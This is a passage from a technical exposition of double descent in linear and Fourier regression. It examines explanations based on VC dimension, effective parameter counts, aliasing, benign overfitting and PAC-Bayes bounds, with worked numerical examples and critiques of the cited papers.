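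Vallet's experiment varied the sample size and kept the number of features fixed, so the peak appeared as a range of sample sizes in which more data made predictions worse. The formula predicts the same effect. With all 100 functions in the model, going from 80 to 98 data points raises the risk from 0.41 to 3.98, and going on to 120 lowers it to 0.25.

Loog and colleagues also point out that some methods show no peak. Support vector machines, which find the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, improved steadily in Duin's experiments.

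### The 2026 result for noisy Fourier series

The exact formula requires independent basis functions, so it doesn't apply when they are all functions of a single input. Belkin and colleagues therefore also analysed a Fourier model, but only without noise and with m above n. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, add noise and cover m both below and above n.

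Their model has D equally spaced points and D waves. The analyst observes a random set of about n points and fits a random set of about m waves. On average, the target has equal squared weight on every wave. Write a = n/D, b = m/D, and q for the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. As D grows with a and b fixed, the squared error over all D points, as a fraction of the target's total square, approaches

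1 − 2b + (1 + q) × b(1 − b)/(a − b), if m < n

1 − 2a + (1 + q) × a(1 − a)/(b − a), if m > n

Both expressions become infinite at m = n. The error excludes the noise in new responses, so it corresponds to excess risk. When m > n, error falls with each added wave and reaches 1 − (1 − q)a when the model contains all the waves. When m < n, error rises from the first wave if q is at least 1. If q is less than 1 and a exceeds (1 + q)/2, error first falls and then rises. For example, with q = 0.04 and 80 of 100 points observed, error falls to 0.82 at about 38 waves, diverges at 80, and drops to 0.23 at 100. The Gaussian model never produces this initial fall when functions enter in random order.

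Xu and colleagues say that the large model usually has the lower error when noise is low, and that the small one may when noise is high, depending on both q and a. Their formulas show more precisely that when q is below 1, the full model has a lower error than any model below the threshold, and when q is above 1, the empty model has the lowest error. The share of points observed does not affect which has the lower error.

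With all D waves, the minimum-norm fit repeats the observed response at every observed point and predicts zero everywhere else. Its error is therefore q at a share a of the points and 1 at the rest, for an average of 1 − (1 − q)a. So the full model beats the empty one exactly when q < 1, meaning that a noisy observation estimates the target at its own location better than zero does. No linear method could improve on zero at the unobserved points, because a target with equal average squared weight on every wave has uncorrelated values at different points. The second descent in this model therefore reverses the rise in error near the threshold but does not make predictions at new inputs better than the empty model's.

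Xu and colleagues also correct a detail in the earlier analysis, the assumption that any selection of points and waves gives a matrix of full rank. With four points, for example, the constant and the fastest wave have the same values at the first and third points, so the matrix for those two points and two functions has rank 1.

### Does VC dimension fall during the second descent?

For a fixed basis, VC dimension equals m and keeps rising past the threshold, so it cannot account for a risk that falls. Lee and Cherkassky argue that it can in classification, if one uses the right estimate of VC dimension. They take from Vapnik a limit for linear classifiers whose training points all lie within distance 1 of the origin:

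h ≤ min(‖w‖², m) + 1

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In a small model, m is the smaller number, so the limit grows with each function. Past the threshold, the minimum-norm weights shrink as m grows, so ‖w‖² takes over and the limit falls. With zero training error and their preferred constants, the relative VC bound becomes

error rate ≤ (3/n) × (h(ln(n/h) + 1) + (ln n)/2)

Lee and Cherkassky tested this on the handwritten digits 5 and 8 from MNIST, with 800 training images and 2,000 test images. Each basis function was a random weighted sum of the pixels, set to zero when negative, and a second version used random waves. For least squares, the threshold was about 800 functions, and both the test error and the squared norm fell beyond it. With 2,000 functions, the squared norm was 3.3 and the test error was 3.7%. They report similar agreement for support vector machines, whose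 threshold was only about 100 functions, and for several other data sets.

The height of the bound depends heavily on the constants. For a squared norm of 3.3, the bound is about 11% with the constants recommended for general use, 3.8% with those for clean data, and 17% with the proved ones. The shape of the curve depends much less on the constants, so tuning them does not by itself undermine the explanation. The other premises need closer examination.

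A VC bound applies to a class chosen in advance, but the norm is known only after fitting. The analyst can fix this by defining classes beforehand with ‖w‖² at most 1, 2, 4 and so on, and dividing the allowed failure probability among them. Giving the class with limit 4 a twelfth of that probability raises the bound by only about one percentage point.

Limiting the norm does not lower VC dimension in the usual sense. Halving all the weights and the constant term leaves every yes/no answer unchanged, so classifiers with small weights can produce every labelling that classifiers with large weights can. The limit involving ‖w‖² applies to a related quantity, which counts a labelling only if every point lies at least a distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. Lee and Cherkassky mention that the literature calls this quantity the scale-sensitive or fat-shattering dimension. Its theorems have different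 constants and logarithmic terms from the bound they use.

They also write that VC dimension depends on the training algorithm. One could try to make this precise by considering only the functions that an algorithm can return. In the running example, though, minimum-norm least squares can return any weighted sum of the 100 functions. It returns the sum with weights w if one training input is proportional to w and has the matching response, and the other 39 inputs are perpendicular to w and have response zero. The class of functions it can return therefore still has VC dimension 100.

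The condition on distance causes the most serious difficulty. To satisfy it, Lee and Cherkassky rescale every function to the range from −1 to 1. But with 2,000 functions, a point can still lie as far as √2000, or about 45, from the origin. If the farthest point is at distance R, the limit on the VC dimension is min(R²‖w‖², m) + 1. Even if the rescaled functions had a mean square of only 0.01, R² would be about 20 and the limit 67. The bound on the error rate would then be 89%, which is higher than the error rate from guessing.

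Leaving out R can also make capacity appear to fall when the classifier hasn't changed. If every function appears twice, the minimum-norm solution splits each weight equally between the two copies, so the predictions stay the same while ‖w‖² halves. The squared distance R² doubles, so R²‖w‖² stays constant.

In the running example, the average squared norm past the threshold is

s_m × n/m + (r_m + σ²) × n/(m − n − 1)

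The second term also appears in the risk, which explains why the norm and the risk peak together. With the largest functions first, the norm falls from 2.9 at m = 42 to 0.90 at m = 53 and 0.43 at m = 100. Between m = 53 and m = 100, the risk rises from 0.440 to 0.667, because the smaller norm partly reflects missing signal. Since R² is about m here, the corrected limit stays between about 43 and 51 throughout, too high to be informative with 40 data points.

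The task also favors large models. The two digits are easy to tell apart, so a model that fits the data exactly fits little noise. When Lee and Cherkassky gave some of the images wrong labels, the best model below the threshold predicted better than the large ones. They suspect that very large models do well because the data sets are large and clean.

### Counting parameters at new inputs

Two other groups keep the trade-off between fit and complexity but measure complexity with a count other than m. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the usual plot puts two ways of adding parameters on one axis. They prove that a minimum-norm fit with m functions is the same as ordinary least squares on n new functions, each a weighted sum of the original m. Below the threshold, each added function gives least squares one more weight to estimate. Above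 it, the number of estimated weights stays at n, and an added function only changes the n new functions.

They separated the two effects on 10,000 MNIST images, using random waves as basis functions. The analyst can build new functions from any number of original ones and keep only the new functions that vary most. When the number of surplus original functions was fixed, test error fell and then rose as more new functions were kept. When the number kept was fixed, error fell as the surplus grew. By changing when they switched between increasing the number kept and increasing the surplus, they could move the peak in test error, remove it or create several peaks. They found the same structure in regression trees, where the 2019 experiment had first enlarged a single tree and then averaged over more and more trees.

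Curth and colleagues compare such models on one scale by counting effective parameters at new inputs. For a given set of training inputs, a linear method's prediction at x₀ is a weighted sum of the training responses, and the sum of the squared weights determines how much the noise in those responses affects the prediction. The effective parameter count is n times the average of this sum over new inputs, so multiplying the count by σ²/n gives the noise part of the excess risk. At the training inputs, the same count equals m up to the threshold and n beyond it. All exact fits make the same predictions at the training inputs, so their error on fresh responses there stays at 2σ² however many functions the model has, and a second descent can appear only at new inputs.

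Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, had proposed a closely related measure. For least squares it is the average of the count at old inputs and the count at new ones. With independent normal functions, it has the expected value

(m/2)(1 + n/(n − m − 1)) for m below n − 1

n(m − 1)/(2(m − n − 1)) for m above n + 1

In the running example, with the largest functions first, the measures compare as follows:

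| Basis size m | Count at old inputs | Count at new inputs | Predictive degrees of freedom | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 22 | 18 | 0.119 |
| 21 | 21 | 47 | 34 | 0.135 |
| 38 | 38 | 1,520 | 779 | 1.94 |
| 42 | 40 | 1,600 | 820 | 2.03 |
| 53 | 40 | 133 | 87 | 0.440 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 34 | 0.667 |

Both of the new counts peak at the threshold, and the fall beyond it does not depend on exact independence. In simulations with 10,000 random correlation patterns, Luan and colleagues found that adding a function past the threshold lowered their measure 98% of the time. They also show that other exact fits to the same data can differ in complexity. In large samples, joining neighbouring points with straight lines uses 0.83n predictive degrees of freedom, while copying the response of the nearest data point uses n.

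Models of equal complexity can still differ in risk. The models with 21 and 100 functions both have about 34 predictive degrees of freedom, but their risks are 0.135 and 0.667. Both counts measure how strongly noise affects predictions, but not the bias that arises because the larger model misses 60% of the signal. Luan and colleagues treat this bias as a separate term and draw one risk curve for each side of the threshold.

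### Aliasing and the position of the peak

Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Aliasing and Label-Independent Decomposition of Risk*, explain the peak as a result of aliasing, a familiar effect in signal processing. If a microphone takes too few samples per second, a high tone can produce exactly the same samples as a low one, and the recording contains a low tone that was never played. The errors that omitted functions cause in a regression model's weights are also aliasing.

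Transtrum and colleagues' decomposition has three parts: the included weights that the data leave undetermined, the omitted functions themselves, and aliasing. They treat noise as another omitted component. The first two parts change in opposite directions as m grows, so the peak must come from aliasing. The size of the aliasing part depends on how much the fitting formula can magnify a small vector of responses. They prove that this magnification cannot decrease when a new column of Φ is linearly independent of the earlier ones, and cannot increase when it is a weighted sum of them. With random inputs, the first n columns are usually independent and every later one depends on them, so magnification is greatest at m = n.

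The theorem also shows why the risk need not peak at m = n. With 40 equally spaced inputs and 40 suitable waves, the columns of Φ are perpendicular, as in the earlier example with 15 waves. Noise then adds only σ² to the risk at this threshold, whereas with random inputs its effect there is infinite. The discrete Fourier transform is this kind of regression, and engineers routinely apply it to noisy signals. Transtrum and colleagues studied a model of the energies of metal alloys in which many columns depend on earlier ones. They found several peaks below m = n and none at m = n.

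Their analysis also explains the final rise in the running example. When the most useful functions come first, later ones add little new signal but leave more of the existing weights undetermined. Transtrum and colleagues call this over-modelling, and note that it does not appear in most theoretical studies because those use random functions of equal importance.

### When an exact fit to noise is harmless

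Past the threshold, the noise term in the running example approaches its minimum σ² only if m is far larger than n, and by then the fit misses nearly all the signal. This conflict arises because all the functions in the example vary equally strongly, and a set in which some vary more strongly than others can avoid it.

Suppose there are 40 data points and the target is a linear combination of five strong functions, each with variance 1. Add 4,000 weak functions with variance 0.001 each, with all the functions independent. The vectors of weak-function values at different data points are nearly perpendicular and have a squared length of about 4, so they contribute close to 4 times the identity matrix to ΦΦᵀ. The minimum-norm solution therefore gives the strong functions almost the same weights as ridge regression with λ = 4/40 = 0.1, which shrinks them by about 9%. The weak functions fit the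 rest of the training responses, including most of the noise. Their values at a new input are unrelated to those at the training inputs, so the fitted noise largely cancels in the prediction. It adds about σ²n/4,000 = 0.01σ² to the risk, while estimating the five strong weights adds roughly σ² × 5/40.

In 2020, Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler proved a general version of this result for the minimum-norm solution. For uncorrelated functions with variances v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ …, noise adds an excess risk of order

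σ²(k/n + n/R), where R = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)²/(vₖ₊₁² + vₖ₊₂² + …)

Here k is the smallest number of strong functions that must be removed for the variances of the remaining functions to add up to at least a fixed multiple of n times the largest remaining variance. R measures how many weak functions the noise is spread across, and equals 4,000 in the example above. An exact fit is nearly harmless when k is much smaller than n, R is much larger than n, and the strong functions account for most of the target. The total number of functions matters only through these quantities.

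Uniform convergence has difficulty explaining such cases. An exact fit has zero training error but a risk of at least σ², so any valid bound on the gap between them must be at least σ². To show that the excess risk is small, the bound must therefore be accurate to within a small fraction of σ². In 2020, Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro examined a similar regression problem, in which the minimum-norm fit approaches the lowest possible risk. They proved that bounding the gap for every function with small weights cannot show that any learning takes place. Uniform convergence did work when they bounded the risk only of functions with small weights that fit the training data exactly, a class that depends on the data.

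*PAC-Bayes* bounds take another approach, which *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* recommends for all these phenomena. Its simplest version gives every function f in a countable list a share P(f) before seeing the data, with the shares adding up to at most 1. If the loss lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function on the list satisfies

risk ≤ training error + B√((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

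For N functions with equal shares, ln(1/P(f)) is ln N, as in the earlier bound for finite lists. With unequal shares, a function the analyst considered plausible in advance gets a tighter bound, and adding implausible functions to the list barely loosens the bounds for the others. Full PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a weighted collection of functions. The analyst can set the shares by description length, giving a larger share to a function whose shortest description takes fewer bits.

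The paper illustrates the principle with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty that grows with the power of x. The model can fit pure noise exactly, but it fits simple data with a simple curve. The VC dimension is 151 in both cases, whereas a bound based on description length can differ between the two fits. For large neural networks, the paper cites a bound of 16.6% on the error rate of an image classifier with millions of parameters. It also cites bounds that fall with the error during the second descent, because larger trained networks can be easier to compress.

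It also says that in linear models, effective dimensionality, which has the same formula as the effective degrees of freedom of ridge regression, falls once the number of basis functions passes the threshold. Curth and colleagues disagree, and they are right when the penalty is fixed and the functions are unscaled. In that case, adding a function cannot lower the nonzero eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ, so effective dimensionality cannot fall.

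PAC-Bayes bounds need a loss bounded by some constant B, and they too must allow for a gap of at least σ² when a model fits noisy data exactly. They also need far more data than the running example provides. With 50,000 examples, they can limit the gap to 0.1B at 95% confidence for a function described in about 1,400 bits. With 40 examples, the limit is 0.35B even for a function described in 10 bits.
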